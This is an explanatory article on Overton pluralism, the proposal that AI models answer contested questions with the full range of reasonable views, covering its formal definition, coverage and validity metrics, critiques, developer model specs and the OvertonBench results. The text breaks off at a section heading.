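# Overton pluralism: AI models that answer with the range of reasonable views

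## What Overton pluralism asks of a model

Overton pluralism is a proposed standard under which an AI model should present all the reasonable answers to a question that has no single established answer, instead of picking one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named and defined it in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. The paper is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and belongs to the field of alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. People disagree about taxes and about whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, and the same chatbot has to answer everyone, yet most work in the field proceeds as if there were one set of intentions and values to match.

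A chatbot's answers depend heavily on its training. Developers start with a base model, which only predicts text, and turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Everybody's ratings feed into one score, so the assistant is fitted to an "average" preference. Sorensen and colleagues object that this treats differences among people as noise, when they are information about what people value.

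Suppose that 60 of 100 raters like an answer in favour of rent control, 40 like an answer against it, and all of them feel equally strongly. The first answer has the higher average score, so training an assistant to maximise that score favours giving it every time. Users would then never see the answer the other 40 prefer. Raters may prefer a third answer that lays out both positions, in which case the same training would reward that one. Sorensen and colleagues leave this possibility open, though they point to evidence that people like assertive answers. They worry about a model that gives a single reasonable answer, chosen "idiosyncratically or in a biased fashion", to a reader who can't tell that there were others.

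Overton pluralism is named after Joseph Overton, an American policy analyst who proposed that an idea's political prospects depend mainly on whether it falls within the range the public finds acceptable at the time. This range, called the Overton window, can shift, widen or shrink. Sorensen and colleagues extend the concept from public policy to any question, and they replace public acceptability with reasonableness, a broader test that an answer can meet through evidence or popularity. In their usage, a moral dilemma has an Overton window, and so does a mathematical problem that can be proved in several ways.

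### The definition, step by step

An answer to a question is *correct* if someone can verify it conclusively, or if nearly everyone would agree with it whatever their background. Many questions have no such answer, so the paper also defines a weaker category. An answer is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

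A view counts as reasonable if it passes either test. A hypothesis about the cause of a disease can qualify on the evidence even if only a few specialists hold it, and a view about eating meat can qualify simply because many people hold it. The definition also allows restrictions from above, such as for safety, so a developer could exclude a widely held view that would be dangerous to present. It does not specify how large a significant swath is or who weighs the evidence, and critics have much to say about both.

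The Overton window of the question is the set of all its reasonable answers:

W(x) = {y ∈ Y | (x, y) ∈ R}

Here R is the collection of all pairs in which the answer is a reasonable one for the question. A set of responses is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every answer in W(x). A single response can qualify too, if it synthesises the whole set. For a chatbot this is the case that matters most, since a user normally reads one reply. A model M, finally, is Overton-pluralistic if its output for a given question is the window itself:

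M(x) = W(x)

*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, repeats all five steps of the definition in the same words. It also reproduces an example of a synthesised response to the question of whether governments may moderate public content on social media. According to the sample answer, many people object because moderation endangers free speech, others accept it to prevent terrorism, and a few think it necessary against misinformation. The words "many" and "a few" roughly indicate how much support each view has, but the definition does not require them. It only sorts answers into those inside and outside the Overton window, without weighting them.

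Because the last step is an equality, a model can fail either by leaving out a reasonable view or by including an unreasonable one. The second failure is easy to forget because "pluralism" suggests that more views are better. A model that answers a question about vaccines with every opinion on the internet will probably leave out no reasonable view, but it fails because it includes unreasonable ones.

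### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define two other standards alongside this one. *Steerable pluralism* is the property of a model that answers faithfully from a given perspective when someone asks it to. The perspective can be a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group. Formally the model receives a second input, a, and its response M(x, a) has to be consistent with a. *Distributional pluralism* is the property of a model that gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If G is the population, then over many samples the model's probability of giving answer y should match the share of G that gives it:

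P_M(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x)

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, distinguish the three using the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their hypothetical city, half the residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

Suppose a model always replies that some residents want car-free streets across the city, some want them with exemptions for certain drivers, and some want to leave access as it is. This reply covers the window, so the model is Overton-pluralistic. But the model is not steerable, because it gives the same overview even when a user asks it to answer as someone who puts access for people with limited mobility first. It is not distributionally pluralistic either, because it gives the overview every time, whereas each resident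 picks one of the three positions.

A second model, given the same request about limited mobility, replies that the city should expand car-free streets only where disabled drivers and their carers keep access, because a person who cannot walk far cannot reach any shop on a closed street. This reply faithfully represents the requested perspective, so it passes the steerable test. But if the model gives the same reply when no perspective is requested, it leaves out two of the three positions and presents only the one that 30% of residents hold.

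The third model gives one position per reply. Over a hundred samples, it argues for broad expansion about 50 times, for exemptions about 30 times and for the status quo about 20 times. These proportions match opinion in the city, but every reply fails the Overton test. A resident who asks once has about a one-in-five chance of seeing only the case for the status quo. If the model keeps answering in the same proportions after a user specifies a perspective, it also fails the steerable test.

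One model could offer both Overton and steerable pluralism, giving the overview when asked only the question and following a perspective when a user supplies one. Overton and distributional pluralism are harder to reconcile because they set different requirements for the reply to the same question, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that the two may be at odds. They see each as suited to different uses. A researcher who wants to try out a survey on simulated respondents needs the right frequencies, and an overview of opinion is useless for that. Somebody who wants to think a question through needs the overview rather than the frequencies.

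Variety alone does not prove any of the three, as Wu and Bodhwani stress, because a model may produce many different answers that nobody in the relevant population supports. Overton pluralism can also be confused with the "political Overton windows" of language models that Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) map in *POW*. Those windows are the range of political positions that a model will argue for, not the range of views that one answer covers.

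### How to measure it

To score a model, researchers need to write down the window. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population for its responses to a question and grouping the responses into clusters, for instance by similarity of meaning. Each cluster is a candidate for a reasonable answer. To narrow the candidates down, researchers could poll people again on which answers are reasonable, set a minimum level of support, or apply a top-down filter. The result is a reference set, a list of views that stands in for W(x). Researchers would then extract the views from the model's response and compare them with the list. The published version of the paper added these survey steps; the first preprint, of February 2024, assumed that someone could define a window for each question.

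The authors propose the standard measures of precision and recall for the comparison. Wu and Bodhwani call the same two quantities validity and coverage. Write V for the set of views in the answer and H for the reference set, with vertical bars for the number of views in a set:

coverage = |V ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |V ∩ H| / |V|

An answer loses coverage when it omits a view on the list and validity when it includes one that is not on the list. Both scores equal 1 only when the answer's views match the list exactly, which is the condition M(x) = W(x) with the reference set in place of the window. In the car-free streets case, an answer that presents only the exemptions view has a validity of 1 and a coverage of one third. An answer with all three positions plus two that no resident supports has a coverage of 1 and a validity of three fifths. Wu and Bodhwani add that a scorer has to remove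 duplicates, or paraphrases of one position could count as several.

Both scores depend on choices made before the model answers. If the minimum level of support is set at 25%, the residents who want to keep current access drop out of the reference set, and the three-part overview, which had been perfect, now contains an invalid view. If the clustering instead merges the two groups that favour expansion, the reference set shrinks to "expand" and "keep", and an answer that never mentions exemptions can have full coverage. The survey steps also treat the two tests of reasonableness differently. They find only answers that people give, so an answer that has suggestive evidence behind it but that no respondent mentions never becomes a candidate, although the definition would admit it.

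The paper also sketches a second method, in which researchers list the *unreasonable* answers to a question as well. They then use an entailment model, a program that judges whether one text follows from another, to detect which reasonable and unreasonable answers a response implies. At least one prominent study has prioritized coverage in practice. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) restates the equality but scores only the share of the window that a response covers.

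### Uses and limits

Sorensen and colleagues are mainly concerned with advice. They cite research in which language models gave confident but inconsistent advice, or slanted advice, and this affected users' later judgements. They argue that a reply setting out several considered positions should encourage deliberation over snap judgement. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) adds that such replies acknowledge uncertainty and guard against sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with whoever is talking to it. The sycophancy argument is plausible, at least in theory, because a model that has to present every reasonable view is less able to present only the user's.

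Another use is in scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. The authors think a range of answers could help a person judge a model's output, even when the question has one true answer that the person does not yet know. They also mention mathematical proof, where one may want a model to try several approaches.

A reply that contains several views has to be long enough to hold them, and "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" acknowledges that other kinds of pluralism may suit short answers better. A multiple-choice question, for example, leaves no room for a synthesis. The paper also warns of false balance, in which a badly drawn window leads a model to present views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. It suggests stating the support or certainty for each answer along with its content, which goes beyond what M(x)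 = W(x) requires, but notes that the language models of the time were poor at this.

Researchers have worked far more on the other two standards. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they pursue and by whose views they use as the yardstick. Because some papers fell into more than one category, there were 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and 4 for Overton pluralism. The survey covers only work that met its strict criteria, so these are not counts for the whole field. One explanation for the gap, given in Sorensen's dissertation, is that researchers can often use opinion polls and other existing data to test whether a model matches a population or follows a perspective, but they need new judgements from people to test Overton pluralism.

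## Who sets the range, and whether a range is the right answer

Coverage and validity both compare an answer with a list of reasonable views, so they are only as good as the list. Critics dispute what belongs on it and who should write it, and some doubt that a user with a problem to solve wants to be given several views.

### Two tests in one word

The 2024 definition admits an answer that has either evidence or popularity, and an answer can have one without the other. Suppose people in a town have been falling ill, and a resident asks a chatbot why. Four in ten residents blame a nearby factory, although three careful studies have found no link. Only a handful of specialists suspect a contaminant in the wells, based on one small study. Both explanations belong in the window, the factory because many people believe it and the wells because there is some evidence for it. A reply can satisfy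 the definition by including both, without telling the resident which is popular and which has evidence.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones and intend Overton pluralism for questions with no single established answer. That excludes settled matters, such as the shape of the Earth, but it doesn't resolve the town's case, where the evidence against the factory is strong but short of proof. Many disputes in medicine and economics are similar.

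A better repair is to let popularity count only where people disagree about values. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a position paper, moves in this direction by reserving Overton pluralism for legitimate trade-offs between values, above what it calls an objective floor. If questions of fact belong to the floor, the factory explanation is excluded. But someone still has to sort the questions, and many combine fact and value. A question about rent control, for example, can involve both the factual issue of whether it reduces the supply of housing and the value judgment of whether sitting tenants deserve priority over newcomers.

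Later papers have changed the test for which views belong in the window, mostly without saying so. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) defines the window as W(t), the set of perspectives society considers acceptable at time t. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the word "reasonable" but explains the window as the ideas "considered acceptable within the mainstream". *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) combines "rational breadth" and "socially acceptable viewpoints" in one sentence. Wu and Bodhwani write mostly of "human-supported" views and sometimes of "defensible" ones, though a view can have many supporters without being defensible.

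Acceptability is a different test from both of the original ones. The well explanation would probably pass because it is unpopular but offends nobody, while a view with good evidence that people find shocking would fail. In the late 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis had figures suggesting that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, but much of the profession rejected the idea. His view would have qualified on the evidence under the 2024 definition, but might have failed a test of acceptability among doctors. Unpopular moral views can't qualify on evidence under either wording. For example, the first campaigners for women's suffrage had arguments rather than suggestive evidence, and few people agreed with them.

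The vocabulary also recalls the political philosopher John Rawls, who wrote of "reasonable pluralism" in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) borrow his phrase for the practice of presenting all reasonable viewpoints, which they call closely related to Overton pluralism. For Rawls, a free society will always contain people with conflicting but reasonable views of how to live, and political theory has to start from that fact. He judges reasonableness by how people treat one another, not by popularity or a review of the evidence. Reasonable citizens offer others fair terms of cooperation and accept that people who think carefully may still disagree. A majority that wants to outlaw a minority's religion fails this test, however large it is. Fisher and colleagues note that Rawls left "reasonable" vague on purpose. A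 theory of the state can perhaps leave the term vague, but a researcher who has to write down a reference set needs a more definite meaning.

### Who draws the boundary

Experts, survey respondents or the developer could decide which views the range includes. Sorensen and colleagues concede that panels of experts would be hard to scale to the number of questions people ask. Surveys scale better, but their results depend on whom the researchers survey. If a religious minority makes up 4% of a country, and three quarters of its members hold a view on burial that nobody else shares, the view has 3% support nationally. A 5% threshold would exclude it if the survey were national, but a survey of the minority alone would show 75% support.

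Wu and Bodhwani therefore argue that anyone claiming pluralism must state whose preferences define success. They also warn that sampling errors are larger for smaller groups, and a national survey of 1,000 people would include only about 40 members of this minority. They found no eligible tests of Overton pluralism by country or subgroup in the literature they reviewed. The boundary also moves over time, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues advise treating scores as "situated measures, not universal truths" and updating benchmarks as public debate changes.

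In practice, the people who build a system make many of these decisions, sometimes for technical reasons. Fu and colleagues define their window by social acceptability, but they trained on machine-generated perspectives that people later reviewed. They then used a language model to add perspectives until every situation had at least five. This makes the training material varied, but it also sets a minimum width for the window before anyone has checked whether a given situation has five reasonable answers.

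The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, distinguishes two levels of choice. At the first, developers choose an account of values and a way to measure them. At the second, somebody determines who has the legitimate authority to make those choices, and by what process. In a talk the same year, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh described a review of projects in the field. Developers had decided, with "a little bit of randomness" and little justification, whom to ask, whether to collect comparisons or written principles, and how to combine the results. They left their assumptions about legitimacy implicit. Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to pluralism hides an approach that still imposes one set of values. A paper with the same title as the talk, *Value pluralism and AI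 value alignment*, calls recent pluralistic and collective efforts "democratically suspect".

A project by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, illustrates the second level. In 2025 the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how its models should behave on value-sensitive matters. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Where their preferences differed from OpenAI's rules, the company decided whether to change the rules. It changed some and declined to change others, citing practical difficulties.

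Sorensen and colleagues reply that drawing the window is "a necessary difficulty in order to be precise in measuring pluralism". Anyone who draws one should justify the choices and state their limits. This is a good answer to the complaint that the standard is hard to apply. A developer who has to publish a reference set exposes assumptions that would otherwise go unnoticed in the training data, and critics can then argue about the 5% threshold. But the reply doesn't answer Kasirzadeh's objection, because a developer can fully document a window without having any authority to draw it.

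Kasirzadeh also argues that no single implementation of value pluralism is correct, and that treating pluralism as good for everyone contradicts pluralism itself. These arguments weigh against making Overton pluralism a universal rule for chatbots, but much less against the position of Sorensen and colleagues, who say that none of their definitions of pluralism is desirable in every case.

### False balance

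When a reply lists views side by side, weak ones can seem more credible than they are. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism" and count it among the costs of presenting every reasonable view. As a remedy, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each answer or its certainty, but many people can believe an answer that has little evidence behind it. If the chatbot tells the resident that 40% of the town blames the factory, it reports the support correctly but makes the weakest explanation look like the strongest. The resident needs to hear that three studies found no link to the factory and that one small study points to the wells.

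For factual disputes, the remedy works only if the reply gives the evidence, with popularity added at most as background. For disputes about values, there may be no comparable evidence, and a reply can give only the arguments and the number of people on each side. Those numbers are often missing, and a model that writes "most people think" without them is guessing. Sorensen and colleagues note, in discussing distributional pluralism, that for many open-ended questions it is unclear whether any data on the frequency of answers exist.

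Their 2024 warning that language models were bad at conveying certainty is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But even a perfectly calibrated model could not report poll results where no poll has been taken.

Readers also may not adjust for labels as they should. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which politically biased models influenced people's decisions even when those people knew about the bias. This evidence is indirect, because a warning about a slanted model differs from a note on the strength of one view among several. Still, a sentence saying that the evidence for a view is weak may not cancel the effect of a well-written paragraph in favour of it.

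### Fairer, but not neutral

Fisher and colleagues argue that no chatbot can be politically neutral, even if it answers with a list of views. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they give several reasons why it is impossible. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Moderate views are a political position too, so taking the middle is not neutral. Silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality would also be impossible to verify, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and nobody can fully know the intentions behind it. Language models face technical obstacles as well, because their training data and human raters have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular reply.

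Some of these arguments apply to Overton pluralism more than others. The point about the middle of the spectrum is an objection to a model that answers every question with a compromise, not to one that lists several views. The point about values does apply, because a list treats disagreement as legitimate, and a believer who thinks there is one right answer about abortion will not find that neutral. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge a narrower kind of neutrality, which requires only that the justification for political principles not assume that one way of life is superior. They allow that this may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance.

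"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It" describes eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Four apply to a single reply: refusing, avoiding the question, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling a biased answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system: treating all users alike, mirroring each user's own leanings, and providing an account of the system's biases. The last relies on a market of differently biased systems. The paper considers presenting all reasonable views useful, fair and respectful of the user's agency, but does not credit it with safety or clarity. Long answers can overload a reader, and they may include irrelevant material for the sake of coverage.

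Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques models used. On 3,000 prompts built from 150 political questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time. The researchers wanted direct answers on another 48 statements, drawn from the UN's declaration of human rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, still gave a range of views on 68.8% of them. GPT-4o classified the replies, and people who checked a small sample agreed with it 75% of the time, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The test also recorded only whether a reply offered several views, not whether it offered all the reasonable ones.

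Sorensen and colleagues write that pluralism "may never be completely neutral" but can be considered a fairer response. This is persuasive when the alternative is a single answer that the model picks arbitrarily, because the reply now includes views the model would have omitted. But it doesn't help to choose between two different lists of views. Giving every view equal space favours small groups relative to their numbers, while giving views space in proportion to how many people hold them favours the majority. A fairer reply may also not look neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage of views tended to receive worse ratings for political slant.

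### When someone needs one answer

A person who has until Friday to accept a job offer and asks whether to take it may already know the considerations on both sides, so even an accurate overview can be useless to them. An overview helps most before the user has thought much about the question. Later, the user can supply priorities and ask for a recommendation, which calls for steerable pluralism. This objection is therefore manageable in conversation, provided that the model moves on from the overview when asked.

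Overton pluralism is harder to achieve when the system has to act. If two patients need the same ventilator, a hospital's triage software can't carry out every reasonable allocation. Sorensen and colleagues say that their definitions extend to other outputs, including actions, but their examples for agents use steerable and distributional pluralism. The condition M(x) = W(x) makes sense for a text that can contain several answers, but it has no obvious counterpart for an agent that can take only one action. *From Talk to Triage* argues that pluralism is necessary but not sufficient for alignment, and that researchers should assess an AI system's actions as well as its values, in the context where people rely on it. An overview of the reasonable triage rules could still help the hospital's staff and patients choose one in advance, but they would need some other method to make the choice.

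### Rival answers to disagreement

The most familiar method is to average people's preferences, as standard training on human feedback does. This always produces a decision, but it can leave a large minority with nothing. Another method is to look for a statement that people on different sides accept. Sorensen and colleagues cite a DeepMind project that trained a language model to write consensus statements, which participants preferred to any individual's own statement. They also cite Twitter's Community Notes, which relies on agreement between users who usually disagree. A consensus statement gives a group something to act on, but a reader who sees only the statement may not learn what the group still disagrees about.

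A modelled jury is more flexible. Researchers choose a set of people, estimate how highly each would score a possible answer, and combine the scores with a welfare function, a rule for turning many individual scores into one. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of such rules:

w_α = ((1/n) Σ j_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here j_i is the score from juror i, n is the number of jurors, and α sets how much weight the rule gives to jurors with low scores. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary average. At α = 1 the geometric mean replaces it, and as α grows without limit the result approaches the score of the least satisfied juror. The choice of α can change the winner. Suppose that the 100 raters who split 60 to 40 over rent control sit as jurors and give these invented scores:

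| Answer | Score from each of the 60 | Score from each of the 40 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 2 |
| Against | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Overview of both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The answer in favour wins narrowly under plain averaging, but the overview wins under either of the other settings. So a jury can endorse an Overton-pluralistic reply if its members like such replies well enough and the rule protects dissatisfied members. A jury can also pick a single action, which an overview can't do. But it needs a lot of data about each juror, and it assumes that one juror's score of 9 means the same as another's. Many philosophers who believe in plural values deny that such values share a scale. Overton pluralism avoids that problem because it doesn't add up scores.

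Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reject preference matching altogether and propose that the people with a stake in a system negotiate the standards it follows. Their proposal directly addresses Kasirzadeh's question about authority. It could also work alongside Overton pluralism, with the negotiators deciding when a model should give an overview and what the overview must contain.

### What developers tell their models

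Companies have written their own rules for contested questions. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it said it wanted Llama to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" (quoted in Poole-Dayan and colleagues). That comes close to Overton pluralism only when an issue has two sides. A reply about the car-free streets that gave the cases for broad expansion and for no change would satisfy Meta's wording but leave out the view of residents who want exemptions.

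OpenAI's rules were more detailed. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) sorted questions by type. For factual questions, the model was to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it was generally to present laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Fundamental violations of human rights were an exception, and the model was to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Sorting questions this way removes much of the conflict between evidence and popularity, because the popularity of a factual error doesn't count in its favour.

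Under the 2025 Spec, models were supposed to give the strongest arguments for each significant view on topics with several perspectives, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This guards against false balance, which the formal definition does not. But like the word "reasonable", the rule combined acceptance and evidence without a way to weigh them when they conflict. It also covered significant views rather than all reasonable ones. And a model could comply without giving any range. If a user asked whether it believed in affirmative action, it could reply that it had no opinion and offer to present some perspectives. OpenAI wanted a different approach to personal matters. When a user asked whether to leave a partner, the model in the sample answer asked when the user's feelings had begun to change, without making a recommendation or surveying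 opinion.

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The new Spec groups its guidance around five underlying values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with its predecessor and judged the two philosophically and practically similar. That judgement is about the whole document, so some rules on contested questions may have changed. Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Instead, the model should raise considerations that the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user. This shares Overton pluralism's aim of helping people to deliberate, but a model could follow it by mentioning one neglected point rather than the full range.

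Mowshowitz says Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action, which presumably leaves more to the model's judgement about when to give a range of views. OpenAI relies more on rules and worked examples. Mowshowitz's main criticism of its new Spec is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases.

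## How much of the range models cover, judged by people who hold the views

Scoring coverage requires knowing which views people hold and whether a reply represents them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, OvertonBench, gets both from the same people. Participants write down their own view on a question and then rate how well each model's reply represents it, so nobody has to judge whether a reply represents someone else's view.

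### How OvertonBench works

The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They used 60 questions, including 15 on contested policies such as tariffs and gun control, which came from Model Slant (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), a dataset on the perceived political bias of chatbots. The other 45 came from PRISM, a collection of questions that people in many countries wrote for chatbots. These 45 are about values and everyday life, such as whether soulmates are real or whether children should look after their parents in old age.

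Each participant answered three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. They wrote a short statement of their view and rated how well replies from eight models, all released in 2024 or early 2025, represented it, on a scale from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"). They also voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other people.

The votes determine what counts as a view. An algorithm groups participants who agree and disagree with the same statements, without fixing the number of groups in advance, and each group becomes a viewpoint cluster. A reply covers a cluster if the members' average rating is at least 4. The clusters serve as the reference set, so a reply's coverage is the share of clusters it covers. The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over n questions:

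OvertonScore(M) = (1 / n) Σ coverage(M, xᵢ)

A weighted version counts each cluster by its share of participants.

On gun control, the algorithm found six clusters. Suppose a reply represents only the 61% of participants who want stricter laws and a group of about 5% who accept regulation but affirm the right to bear arms. Its coverage is 0.33 (two clusters of six), but its weighted coverage is 0.66 (61% plus 5% of participants). OpenAI's o4-mini received these scores. The other seven models covered no cluster on this question.

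The two versions can differ a lot. On climate policy, o4-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each covered one of four clusters, for a coverage of 0.25, but o4-mini's cluster held 80% of the participants and Llama's held 5%.

### The scores

Poole-Dayan and colleagues adjust the scores for the difficulty of the questions:

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political questions | Everyday questions |
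|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

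The average model covers 39% of the clusters. Covering exactly one cluster per question would score 17%, so on average the models represent more than one view. Only Gemma's unweighted score differs reliably from the average, and the order of the other seven models could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek V3 is significantly above average on the weighted score (p = 0.035), but one p-value that low among eight tests would not be surprising.

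The weighted scores look worse when compared with their baseline, the 0.524 that a chatbot would score if it satisfied only the largest cluster on every question. Only DeepSeek V3 beats that baseline. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that models often fail to cover the majority view. They also suggest a statistical reason: people in a large cluster don't all agree on whether a reply represents them, so an average of 4 is harder to reach than in a cluster of one, where a single rating of 4 is enough.

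If a view counts as covered whenever at least one of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.69, or 0.77 weighted. So some models cover many of the views that others miss. This score probably overstates coverage somewhat, because a small cluster has eight chances to be satisfied with a reply.

The models rank very differently on the two sets of questions. DeepSeek V3 comes last on the political questions and first on the everyday ones, while o4-mini falls from first to seventh. Developers therefore need to specify the kind of question when they assess whether a model is pluralistic. o4-mini's lead on the political questions looks solid, because its weighted score of 0.540 is far above the average (p = 0.0001) and it also came first in an earlier version of the study, with 100 participants and 30 questions.

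### When one person is a view

A cluster in OvertonBench can consist of a single participant, and it counts as much as a cluster of fifty. On gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 clusters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two of them, for a coverage of 0.154, but those two held 82% of the participants. The published shares imply that 61 people answered this question and that the other 11 clusters had one person each. Without the one-person clusters, Claude's coverage would rise to 1.

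DeepSeek R1 scored twice as high as Claude on the same question because it satisfied two more people. The error can also raise a model's score. Claude's coverage of 0.25 on diversity programmes comes from one participant out of about 60.

OvertonBench can count a view held by one person in 60, which is hardly a "significant swath" of the population, and it has no step that checks whether the view qualifies on the evidence instead. Poole-Dayan and colleagues apply none of the filters that Sorensen and colleagues had suggested, so their window includes every view in the sample, reasonable or not. Part of the gap between 0.39 and 1 therefore comes from views that the definition of Overton pluralism would not require a model to include. The weighted score reduces this problem, since a view held by one participant adds less than 2%, but it also makes a real minority of 5% nearly irrelevant. A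 minimum cluster size would be a better compromise.

The clusters capture differences in opinion, but they overlap. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own cluster and disapproved of 6%. For statements from other clusters, the figures were 49% and 38%. Some of this gap is a result of the method, because the algorithm used the same votes to form the clusters. Since participants approved of about half the statements from other clusters, some clusters may be variants of one position rather than rival answers.

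The cut-off of 4 matters less. Poole-Dayan and colleagues repeated the analysis with cut-offs as low as 3.6, and the same three models still ranked highest, although some of the others changed rank.

### Coverage without validity

OvertonBench cannot measure validity, because that requires a list of the views in each reply, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues don't make one. They measure only whether people felt represented, so a reply could represent every cluster, add a conspiracy theory that no participant held, and still get a perfect score.

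Whether participants feel represented also depends on how prominently and sympathetically the model presents their view, as well as whether the view appears at all. A participant may give a 3 to a reply that states their position accurately in half a sentence, and a 5 to one that argues for it at length and ignores everyone else. Combining these factors in one score is arguably closer to what users care about, but it makes a low score hard to diagnose, because the model may have omitted the view or described it in words its holders would not use. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of length and hedging to future work.

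The same caution applies to the comparison with political slant. In Model Slant, people compared pairs of replies and judged which one leaned further towards the Democrats or the Republicans. Across the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies share, models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted (r = −0.41). Poole-Dayan and colleagues see a potential trade-off between neutrality and representation. But with seven models, the usual 95% interval around that correlation runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, none, or the opposite relationship.

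Pluralism is by definition not reducible to safe, centrist answers, since a bland reply can avoid any partisan lean and still leave out most views. This is true whatever the correlation turns out to be. A later paper, *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which proposes a general framework for evaluating language models, overstates the result by citing the correlation as "proving" this point.

### The automated judge

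Asking 1,208 people about every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested a language model as a substitute, using only the political questions. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written statement and some of that person's ratings of other replies to the same question, and had it predict how the person would rate a new reply.

The judge's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, slightly better than the 0.70 error from averaging the person's ratings of the other seven replies. The judge still depends on ratings that people have already given.

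The headline result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores, where 1 would mean an identical order. To calculate it, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings with predictions, recalculated the scores, and repeated this for each model in turn. The other seven models kept their human ratings each time, which makes high agreement almost inevitable. Moving one model to a random place in a ranking of eight, with the others left in order, still gives an average correlation of about 0.84.

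A stricter test compares the judge's scores for all eight models with the human scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues publish both sets of scores but not the correlation between them, which works out to only about 0.26. It is low largely because the judge ranks Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while the participants rank it seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68. Eight models with similar scores are too few to show whether the judge is accurate, but 0.88 is not good evidence that the judge can rank models by itself.

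Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge mainly as a first filter, with human raters making the final comparison, which is more defensible than relying on the judge alone. The judge's top four included three of the four models that people rated highest, while a random choice of four would include two on average.

They also used the judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188. Human ratings had put the original eight models between 0.219 and 0.358, so the first two would rank near the top and Gemini 3 Pro last. But the judge's scores for the original models were off by about 0.05 on average, and by 0.10 for Claude. An error of that size could move any of the three to the middle of the ranking. The judge gave its lowest score to Gemini 3 Pro, a model from its own family, so it shows no obvious favouritism.

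These models are old by late-2026 standards. The benchmark's project page lists only the original eight, so we can learn little from the human evidence about whether current models cover more of the range.

### Views from online discussions

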